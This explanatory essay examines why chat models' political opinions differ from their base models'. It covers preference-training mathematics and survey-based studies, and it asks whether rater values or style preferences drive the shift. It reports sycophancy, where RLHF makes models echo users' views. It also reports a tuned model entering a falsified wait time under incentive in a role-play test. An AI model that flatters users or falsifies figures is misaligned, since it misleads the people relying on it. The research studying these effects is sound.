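# Why chat models' opinions differ from base models': rater values or rater style preferences

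## How does a text predictor become a chat model, and who rates its answers?

A large language model starts as a text predictor, or *base model*, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which makes it a *chat model*. Part of this training depends on judgments about which of two answers is better. The base and chat versions of a model often answer questions about politics and morals differently, and the difference between their distributions of answers is the *opinion shift*.

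In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked language models to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They ran each model 100 times and swapped the order of the names in half of the runs. The base version of Mistral AI's Mixtral-8×7B named Biden 47 times and Trump 53 times, while the chat version named Biden all 100 times. The contrast is less clear in their other pairs of base and chat models. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B already named Biden in every run as a base model. The base version of Meta's Llama-3-70B named Trump 15 times, but only when Trump's name came first, which looks more like a habit of picking the first option than a political leaning.

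One explanation of the Mixtral result is *rater values*, meaning the raters' own beliefs about the moral or political question. If most raters shared Biden's politics, they may have rated answers with those politics higher. The other explanation is *surface bias*, a preference for a feature such as length, format, tone or agreement, regardless of the answer's position. If warm, careful prose tends to come with Democratic positions, raters who liked such prose could have moved the model toward Biden without considering the election. Potter and colleagues compared only the start and end of the training process, so they did not determine which part of it caused the difference.

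### The stages of training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the opinion shift with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" In the illustration, the base model answers neutrally and the tuned model favors immigration. The same question can show what each stage of training does.

In *pretraining*, developers adjust the network's numerical weights to predict a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. Given the immigration question, the resulting base model produces a likely continuation, which may be an answer, the next item of a questionnaire or the start of an angry forum thread. The probabilities depend on the people who wrote the text and the developers who filtered it. OLMo 3, a model family with public training data, has two pretraining phases. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron,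 Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that broad web text takes 90% of the computation and a smaller, more strictly filtered collection takes the rest.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make each example answer more probable given its prompt. The examples need not include the immigration question. The model learns from them to answer questions and in what register, and it can also pick up the positions they take on related matters. This stage doesn't use comparisons between answers, so any change in opinion comes from the people or models that wrote the examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the OLMo 3 recipe and used 2.1 million examples at this stage, about 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Mistral's developers trained the smaller models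 in *Ministral 3* (2026) to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher model.

The developers then use *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred answer in each pair. Suppose the SFT model has written two answers to the immigration question. Answer A supports immigration in four paragraphs and acknowledges that the subject worries many people. Answer B argues for closing the border in three blunt sentences. A *rater*, a person who compares or scores model answers, picks A. One rater may pick it because they support immigration, and would still pick the pro-immigration answer if it were the short, blunt one. Another may have no view on immigration, or even agree with B, but pick A because it looks more thorough. The first label comes from rater values and the second from surface bias, but the dataset records both as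 A chosen and B rejected.

### From labels to probabilities

Developers can train a *reward model* on these pairs, a model that gives each answer a score. The usual link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

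Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the chance that A wins the comparison. The answers' scores are $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$. The logistic function $\sigma$, written out on the right, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

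The formula also works in reverse, converting a split among raters into a gap in score. If 60% of raters pick A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether six raters in ten firmly favor immigration and four firmly oppose it, or all ten are close to indifferent and lean a little toward the longer text. Each answer has one score, and the formula has no term for who the raters were or why they chose as they did.

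*Preference optimization* is the training that makes preferred answers more likely. In its standard form, developers look for the model with the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible solution is:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

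In this formula $y$ is any possible answer to the prompt $x$, and $\pi^{*}(y \mid x)$ is its probability in the tuned model. Its probability in the starting model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Accounts that skip the middle stage call this the base probability, but the starting model is usually the SFT model. The reward is $r(x,y)$, $\exp$ raises $e$ to the power in the brackets, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum because, for any candidate model, average reward minus penalty can be rearranged as $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the candidate and $\pi^{*}$, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical.

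A small $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), which inverts $\beta$ in its formula, points out that even slight gaps in reward are then greatly amplified. For the gap of 0.41 and a starting model that gives A and B equal probability, the tuned model with $\beta = 1$ gives A 60%, the same share as among the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds for A rise to about 58 to 1, or 98%. A result like Mixtral's 100 to 0 therefore doesn't prove that the raters agreed with one another.

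Experiments show amplification too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on survey questions, with a fixed share of the answers matching the majority view of one demographic group and the rest matching that of another. When the models answered without reasoning first, their answers to the questions covered in training were more lopsided than the data. The training answers were only option numbers, with no differences in length or tone, so opinions in the data can change a model's answers even when style plays no part.

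Surface bias can also shift opinions, but under the formula only up to a limit. Suppose the reward depends only on warmth, supporting and opposing answers start out equally common, and 60% of the supporting answers are warm, compared with 40% of the opposing ones. Supporting answers then make up 60% of the warm answers at the start, so they cannot rise above 60% of the total, however strongly the reward favors warmth. A reward for the position itself has no such limit. The limit applies only if the reward model scores warmth alone. If warmth and support went together in the preference data, a real reward model may come to score support as a sign of warmth, which would remove the limit.

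Developers can approach this optimum in several ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Solving the tuned-policy formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and developers can fit the model directly to the labeled pairs.

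*WildTrace* (2026) describes a typical 2026 recipe as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several answers to one prompt. In OLMo 3, according to Ceron and colleagues, this last stage consists mainly of mathematics and code, so raters' views on immigration have little chance to enter there. The Ministral developers instead follow SFT with an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes two answers and a reward model's ranking of them serves as the label. Human judgment can enter this process only indirectly, through the data used to train the reward model.

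### What counts as a model's opinion

In this literature, a model's *opinion* is a probability distribution over answers, and the term doesn't imply that the model believes anything. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and measured the probability the model gave each answer letter as the next token. They set the refusal option aside and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one. By this definition, a model that splits evenly between "A great deal" and "Not at all" has a different opinion from one that always picks a middle option, though their average answers may be the same.

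Chat models mostly answer in sentences, so researchers classify each answer's *stance*, meaning whether it supports, opposes or is neutral on a disputed matter. Bhatia and colleagues generated five answers to each question and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate the probability of each stance. They then averaged over the answers and over the 50 questions on each topic. When they checked 100 cases by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time. Ceron and colleagues tested consistency more thoroughly. They gave a model 72 versions of each policy statement, with paraphrases, reversals and different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each version. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model takes the same side throughout, and a score near 0 means that its answers are inconsistent.

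The choice of method affects the result. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoid next-token probabilities as their main measure because the position of an option in the list distorts them. They collect free-text answers and have a judge model match each one to a survey option. The judge also makes errors, and it agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample that included unusable answers. Researchers also have to adapt the prompt to get base models to answer. Bhatia and colleagues add "Response:" after the question, while Grief-Albert and colleagues write the opening of an interview and let the model continue it. As a result, a base model and its chat version seldom receive exactly the same prompt. The comparisons also come from open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and OLMo, because developers do not release the base versions of frontier models.

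### Who shapes the labels

Most accounts focus on hired raters. About 40 mostly English-speaking contractors supplied the human feedback for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chat models (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes a voluntary demographic survey that 19 of them answered, so demographic data cover only about half of even this well-documented group.

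Developers influence the ratings through the guidelines they give raters. OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, with an exception for answers that were much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. A rater following this rule applies OpenAI's priorities at least as much as personal ones. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers gave raters more discretion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes their explanation that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and they did not filter workers by how much they agreed.

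Rating guidelines can also explicitly reward surface features. Under the rubric in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), raters judge helpfulness by the quality, clarity and completeness of the information, without considering moral responsibility, and give a zero to answers that lack depth and detail. Raters who follow it will tend to favor longer answers, whatever their own taste. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists style alongside helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty among the behaviors that developers use preference training to instill, so developers often intend a change of tone.

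Users can also supply labels, for instance by rating a reply or choosing between two. Their politics could then enter the data even if no developer recruited raters for their political views. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) explores this with synthetic feedback. It uses DPO to train models on preference pairs based on Democrats' and Republicans' answers to 500 survey questions that sharply divide them.

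Many datasets use an *AI judge*, a model that compares answers and labels preference data in place of a human rater. The judge was itself trained, with its own examples, raters and guidelines. If it rates answer A higher on the immigration question, that may come from the earlier raters' convictions, their liking for long and considerate answers, or the instructions in the judge's prompt.

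## What differences have been found between base and chat models?

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions of nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, with the answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Four of the models were base models. They classed the other five as tuned with human feedback, though at least one had learned only from human-written example answers. All nine models are obsolete, but researchers still use the questions and the scoring method.

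The score is called *representativeness*. For a model $m$ and a group $G$ it is:

$$R_m^G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_m(q),\,D_G(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, and $D_m(q)$ and $D_G(q)$ are the model's and the group's distributions of answers to question $q$. $N_q$ is the number of options, excluding refusal. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of positions it moves. The distance depends on the order of the options, so "A fair amount" is closer to "A great deal" than "Not at all" is. A score of 1 means the two distributions match on every question.

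The score also depends on how spread out the model's answers are. Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four options, and 30%, 20% and 10% choose the other three in order. A model that puts all its probability on the first option, the group's most popular answer, scores 0.67. A model that gives every option 25%, as random guessing would, scores 0.83. A low score can therefore come from too little variety in the model's answers as well as from disagreement with the group.

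This matters for the study's best-known result, a table comparing davinci, OpenAI's largest base model in the set, with text-davinci-003, its newest tuned model.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
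| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The base models came closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to people who were liberal, well-off, well-educated and not religious, which partly matches OpenAI's description of its raters. But text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci for every group in the table. It ended up closest to liberals because its score for them fell least.

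Much of the general fall came from text-davinci-003 putting more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared the model with exaggerated versions of each group's answers, in which the most popular option received nearly all the probability. It closely matched liberals and moderates in this comparison. So the model favored the answers most common among liberals but didn't reproduce the disagreement among them.

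The pattern had exceptions even in 2023. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, with its highest scores for moderates and people on low incomes. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives. OpenAI built text-davinci-002, the predecessor of text-davinci-003, on a different model, code-davinci-002, so the OpenAI comparison is not a strict before-and-after test.

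### Stronger views, and closer to American ones

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used questions written by other language models to test the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference optimization with a reward model trained on human ratings. RLHF led models to express stronger political views and to echo the user's opinions, according to the summary by Ryan, Held and Yang in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). Santurkar and colleagues add that the strong views, on gun rights for example, were typical of the political left. Echoing the user, or *sycophancy*, makes opinions harder to measure, since a model may give different answers to different people.

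Ryan and colleagues compared two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with four chat models built on them. They used every question in an international survey collection that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered, 245 in total. In all four chat models, tuning raised agreement with Americans relative to agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but made no clear difference relative to agreement with people in Brazil, Germany or Australia. Only one of the four, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preference data, while GPT-4 supplied the labels for the others.

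The measure is the change in the gap between a model's agreement with one country and its agreement with another. A model can therefore count as moving toward the United States even if it agrees less with both countries, just as text-davinci-003 moved toward liberals.

Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Starling, one of the four chat models, on 554 questions about countries from the forum AskReddit. On average it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but Starling did not seem to pick up this bias. In a task that involved no opinions, they had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. The base models did about equally badly on all three dialects. Tuning improved accuracy on all three, but most on American English, and the gap grew from about 1% to as much as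 17.1%.

### Smaller shifts in newer matched pairs

Newer chat models still lean left on the OpinionQA measure. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a score of 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. Without the base version, outsiders can't tell how much of this gap came from tuning.

Open-weight models allow a direct comparison, but base models often respond poorly to a bare survey question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the model one politician's answers to 60 questions, then had it predict that politician's next answer. They used the answers of 192 members of the Swiss parliament and tested seven statements about values. Their bias score is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes.

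In most cases tuning changed this bias only a little. For Llama-3.1-70B, the bias on a statement about the free market went from 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, and on one about redistribution from 3.4 to 4.9. The clearest reversal was on the claim that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. About 30% of the politicians whose answers the models were meant to predict agreed with it. The average probability of "yes" was about 51% for the base model and about 3% for the tuned model, so tuning moved the model in a progressive direction, from overestimating the politicians' agreement to underestimating it.

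The change in the models' confidence was larger than most of the changes in which side they favored. Across all questions and politicians, Llama-3.1-70B's average probability of "yes" fell from 55% to 50% after tuning, but the standard deviation rose from 9 to 41 points. The base model stayed near an even split, while the tuned model usually gave a firm yes or no. The tuned model was also more accurate, with 84% of its predictions correct compared with 55% for the base model. Text-davinci-003 had only the question to work from and gave one side nearly all the probability. The tuned Llama model also had a politician's record, and it gave a confident yes for some politicians and a confident no for others.

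*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measures the *perplexity* of party manifestos and parliamentary speeches instead of asking models questions. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability. In five pairs of base and tuned models, the manifestos of social democratic parties were the easiest to predict or close to it, and those of nationalist and radical right parties were the hardest. On a scale from 0 to 4, where equal treatment would give every party family a 2, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.3 for social democrats and 0.4 for nationalists. The tuned version scored 3.1 and 0.6. In speeches from the European Parliament, the parties' perplexities before and after tuning correlated at 0.99.

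Lerner and Yvon conclude that models' political fairness comes from pretraining and that tuning hardly affects it. They define fairness as how well a model predicts each party's language. A model can predict a speech well and still argue against it when a user asks, so tuning could change the opinions in a model's answers without changing this measure much.

### More neutral answers

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses posts by real politicians instead of survey questions. Its benchmark, WorldPOLL, has 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from governing parties and half from the opposition. A model reads a post, identifies its position and then chooses between support, oppose, neutral and not sure. The researchers worded the prompt in five ways, in terms of agreement, support and similar attitudes. They compared the base and tuned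 versions of three models, and the arrows in the table run from base to tuned.

| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement across prompts | Agreement without neutral and unsure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

Neutral answers became more common in all three. Gemma also became less consistent, but the drop disappears once the neutral and unsure answers are removed. After tuning, it switched more often between taking a side and staying neutral, but no more often between support and opposition.

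Osman and colleagues also had models write replies to the posts, and few neutral positions stayed neutral across the different kinds of prompt. Among the positions that stayed the same, most of the chat models supported posts by US Democrats more often than posts by Republicans. A chat model can therefore stay neutral more often than its base version and still favor one side when it takes a position.

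Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, examined the internals of the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and had both complete 84 sentence openings. The base model took sides, but not always the same one. It completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting disaster for the American people, and it called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. The tuned model described the policy or listed arguments for and against. Here tuning replaced a mixture of partisan texts with balanced ones rather than shifting the model to the left or the right.

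Tam compared the models' internal states using a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. The probe was trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to score Republican tweets high and Democratic tweets low. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores covered a range of 1.75 and the tuned model's a range of 0.40. Tam then added features linked to partisan rhetoric to the activations while the models wrote. With a feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. In earlier work on the same tuned model, however, pushing the activations along the whole partisan direction had produced partisan text. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from normal output.

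The claim about neutrality, which rests on the outputs, is better supported than the claim about structure, which rests on the probe scores. The probe was trained only on the tuned model, so, as Tam notes, the base model's scores can't be read as a party lean. The narrower range may also partly reflect format, because on 83 of the 84 prompts the feature that contributed most to the tuned model's score was linked to numbered points and formal citations. The study also covers only one model.

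Tam suggests that forced choice may produce the left lean found in other studies. A model that must agree or disagree cannot give a balanced answer, and its default choice may happen to count as progressive. This could explain part of the lean, but probably not all of it, because Osman and colleagues offered a neutral option and open-ended replies, and most of their models still favored the Democrats' posts.

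### Principles and concrete proposals

The apparent direction also depends on the kind of question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested chat models on Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. He also tested them on 48 Swiss national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, giving them summaries from the official voter booklets.

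On Smartvote, all 66 models fell in a narrow range to the left of the parliament's center. Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and correlated each party's position with the models' agreement with it. For the eight models that took both tests, the average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote, meaning they tended to agree less with parties further to the right, and +0.34 on the referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

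Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when a proposal has costs. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to reject any proposal. Left-wing parties recommended yes more often, so such a model would agree with them less. xAI's Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. A tendency to say no, or to prefer inaction in a moral dilemma, can therefore look like an opinion. The tests also differed in format, with four answer options on Smartvote and two in the referendums.

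Neutrality also varied with the format. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums when given a short German summary, but on 13% when given the full German text.

All of Barmettler's models were chat models, so the study does not measure a shift from base to chat. Barmettler instead cites Faulborn and colleagues, who found that base models start near the political center and that tuning moves them left. But a base model near the center may hold moderate positions or may barely respond to the content of the questions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass, a popular online test, to eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, format and other settings. They changed the order of the options systematically, so a model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option, scores exactly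 at the center on average. Labat and colleagues, whom Lerner and Yvon cite, found that they could not measure base models' bias because the models' survey answers depended too much on wording.

### Moral judgments and moral choices

A model can judge one action to be morally right but choose another. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested both judgment and choice with the same scenarios. In one, a hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes, and the true average is 38. The model first plays Dana, the employee who enters the figure, and chooses an option. In a separate conversation, it reads the same story in the third person and says which option Dana should choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged the honest entry to be right, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

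Some of this difference could come from the change of perspective alone, so each scenario has a twin without the incentive. The effect of pressure is:

$$E = (p_D - p_J) - (p_D^{\text{twin}} - p_J^{\text{twin}})$$

Here $p_D$ is the probability of the wrong option when the model acts, and $p_J$ is the probability of that option when the model judges. If $E$ is positive, the incentive pushes the model's actions toward the wrong option more than it pushes its judgments.

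The most informative comparison is between two chat models that different developers built from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B. Meta's version had an $E$ of 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.036), while Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, had an $E$ of 0.001 (−0.007 to 0.010). Because the pretrained weights were identical, the difference must come from the later training. The effect is small, under three percentage points. A system prompt ordering the wrong action raised that action's probability by about 60 points in both models, so the test could have detected a much larger effect.

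This result shows that two ways of tuning differ, but it doesn't show which of them changed the base model. The base version of Llama had an $E$ of zero, but it could only be tested in plain text. Reblitz-Richardson found that this format can distort results. In the scenarios without an incentive, OLMo-3's tuned version looked more cautious when acting than when judging if given plain text, but less cautious if given its normal chat format. The base model's score is therefore not a reliable starting point. Comparisons between stages of tuning avoid this problem because every stage can use the chat format. Even with no incentive, the DPO stage raised the model's lean toward the advantageous option when it acted, by 1.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.7 points in Tulu 3.

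Chat models sometimes choose in line with their moral judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six chat models about reporting crimes committed by strangers, colleagues, friends and relatives. Their answers to "Do you report it?" were closer to their answers to "Is it right to report it?" than to their predictions of what people do. But the models had nothing to gain from staying silent in these scenarios. A survey of moral opinions can therefore miss differences that appear only when a model has a reason to act against its judgment.

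### Direction, concentration and neutrality

A chat model's opinions can differ from its base model's in three ways. It can favor a different side (*direction*), give less varied answers (*concentration*), or take sides less often (*neutrality*). The table shows each change separately for a made-up base model that answers the same question 100 times.

| Model | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Support among answers that take a side | Support minus oppose |
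|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44 | 20 | 36 | 55% | +8 |
| After a change in direction | 36 | 20 | 44 | 45% | −8 |
| After concentration | 76 | 20 | 4 | 95% | +72 |
| After more neutrality | 22 | 60 | 18 | 55% | +4 |

The last column is a common summary of political lean, but it can mislead. Concentration changes it by far the most, even though the favored side stays the same. Greater neutrality halves it, even though the balance between support and opposition hasn't changed. If the test removes the neutral option, the added neutrality disappears from the results.

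The three forms also need different explanations. A change in direction requires training that favored one position, or a feature that tends to come with it. Concentration requires only a slight initial preference and a small $\beta$, the penalty setting. In the earlier example, a small $\beta$ turned a 60% majority among raters into 98% of a model's answers. Neutrality requires training that favors balanced or noncommittal answers. That preference could come from raters who like careful prose, raters who think a chatbot should stay out of politics, or a developer's instructions.

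## How could rater values and rater style preferences be told apart?

A label records which of two replies a rater picked but not the reason. To see what many labels together can reveal, write the rater's score for a reply as the sum of two parts:

$$r = a \cdot \text{stance} + b \cdot \text{style}$$

For a political question, let stance be 1 if the reply leans left and 0 if it leans right, and let style be 1 if the reply is warm and 0 if it is cool. The weight $a$ stands for rater values and $b$ for surface bias, and $a$ is negative for a rater who prefers right-leaning replies. Suppose the two replies in each pair differ in both stance and style. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the left-leaning reply wins with probability $\sigma(a+b)$ if it is the warm one and $\sigma(a-b)$ if it is the cool one.

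If the left-leaning reply is always the warm one, the data contain only pairs of the first kind. If that reply wins 70% of them, $a+b$ equals $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and the labels determine only this sum. The data fit equally well if raters care only about politics ($a = 0.85$, $b = 0$), care only about warmth ($a = 0$, $b = 0.85$), or lean right but like warmth more ($a = -1$, $b = 1.85$). Collecting more pairs of this kind wouldn't separate $a$ from $b$.

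Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. To separate the effects of two features, researchers need data in which every combination of the two occurs, a condition the paper calls *latent positivity*. The diagram below extends the paper's causal model of preference labels to stance and style. Arrows run from cause to effect.

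```
pretraining text
       |
       v
starting model
       |
       v
candidate replies ----> stance ----+
       |                           |
       +--------------> style -----+
                                   |
rater's convictions (a) -----------+--> label --> reward --> chat model
                                   |
rater's taste in style (b) --------+
                                   |
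developer's value policy           |
       |                           |
       v                           |
rating guidelines -----------------+
```

Stance and style are correlated in a model's replies because the same model produces both. If its training text contained many warm left-leaning passages and many blunt right-leaning ones, its replies will tend to follow that pattern, whoever rates them.

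### Raters who ignore politics can look partisan

In practice the overlap is seldom complete. Suppose the warm reply leans left in 80% of pairs and right in the other 20%. The raters ignore stance and pick the warm reply 70% of the time. The left-leaning reply then wins 70% of the pairs in which it is warm and 30% of those in which it is cool:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

If a researcher counted only wins by political side, the left-leaning reply would win 62% to 38%. Raters who ignored warmth and preferred left-leaning replies 62% of the time would produce the same result. The researcher could tell the two groups apart only by breaking the pairs down by warmth.

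| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Left wins, raters who care only about warmth | Left wins, raters who care only about stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning reply is warm | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Left-leaning reply is cool | 20% | 30% | 62% |
| All pairs | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| New pairs matched for warmth | n/a | 50% | 62% |

So the labels can separate $a$ from $b$ here if someone has measured warmth. Most of the evidence comes from the less common kind of pair, in which the left-leaning reply is cool. These make up 200 of the 1,000 pairs. If the warm reply leaned left 99% of the time, there would be only 10. The left-leaning reply would then win about three of them in one case and six in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

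Reward models have the same problem, because preference labels don't specify which features matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this using truthfulness and instruction-following instead of warmth and politics. They labeled pairs of replies by a known rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight, then trained reward models on data in which the two features were more or less strongly correlated. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs in which the usual correlation was reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out data while rewarding the wrong feature. In UltraFeedback, the widely used preference dataset behind the experiment, the actual correlation between the two features is 0.63.

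### A correct reward model does not solve the problem

Now suppose the reward model learns exactly what the raters wanted. Warm replies score 0.85 more than cool ones, and stance doesn't affect the score. Half of the starting model's replies are warm. As in the labeled pairs, 80% of the warm replies and 20% of the cool ones lean left, so 50% of all its replies lean left.

With $\beta = 0.25$, preference optimization multiplies the odds of a warm reply over a cool one by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$, or about 30. Warm replies rise from 50% to about 97%, and left-leaning replies rise with them:

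$$0.97 \times 0.8 + 0.03 \times 0.2 \approx 0.78$$

The model now leans left in 78% of its replies, although neither the raters nor the reward model cared about politics.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a reply has some feature, such as leaning left, and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, training changes the feature's frequency by:

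$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance measures how much the feature and the exponentiated reward vary together across the starting model's replies, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling term from the earlier formula for the tuned model. In the example, the covariance is about 4.3 and $Z(x)$ is about 15.3, and their ratio gives the rise of 28 percentage points. The feature becomes more common whenever the exponentiated reward is higher on average for replies that have it, even if the reward does not respond to the feature itself.

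The paper is mainly about sycophancy, and its experiments confirm the direction of the effect. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues checked whether a reward model scored replies that agreed with the user higher, on average, than replies that corrected the mistake. They then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. This made agreement more common on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less common on the others.

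If raters cared only about stance and picked the left-leaning reply 62% of the time, the model would give left-leaning replies 88% of the time with the same $\beta$. The two chat models would be hard to tell apart by their politics. In theory, stronger optimization would separate them. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward for stance would produce 99% left-leaning replies, while a reward for warmth alone would reach the limit described earlier, which is 80% here.

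The calculation applies only to replies that can be warm or cool. A single option letter has no tone, so in the formula a reward for warmth can't change which letter the model picks. In a real network, a lean learned from longer replies might still carry over to such answers. A shift on multiple-choice questions is therefore some evidence against the simplest form of the surface-bias explanation, but doesn't refute it.

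### What the two explanations predict

Researchers can intervene at several points in the diagram. The table lists the predictions of each explanation, taken alone, for a model whose opinions have moved left.

| Intervention | If rater values caused the shift | If surface bias caused the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit raters with different politics | Opinions move toward those of the new raters | Opinions stay the same if the new raters like the same style |
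| Match the two replies for style | Left-leaning replies still win more often | Each side wins half of the pairs |
| Flip a reply's stance and keep its style | Raters favor the left-leaning version | Raters pick both versions equally often |
| Replace the raters with an AI judge | The shift weakens, or follows the judge's politics | The shift remains if the judge likes the same style |
| Stop after SFT | The shift has not happened yet | The shift has not happened yet |

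#### Changing the raters

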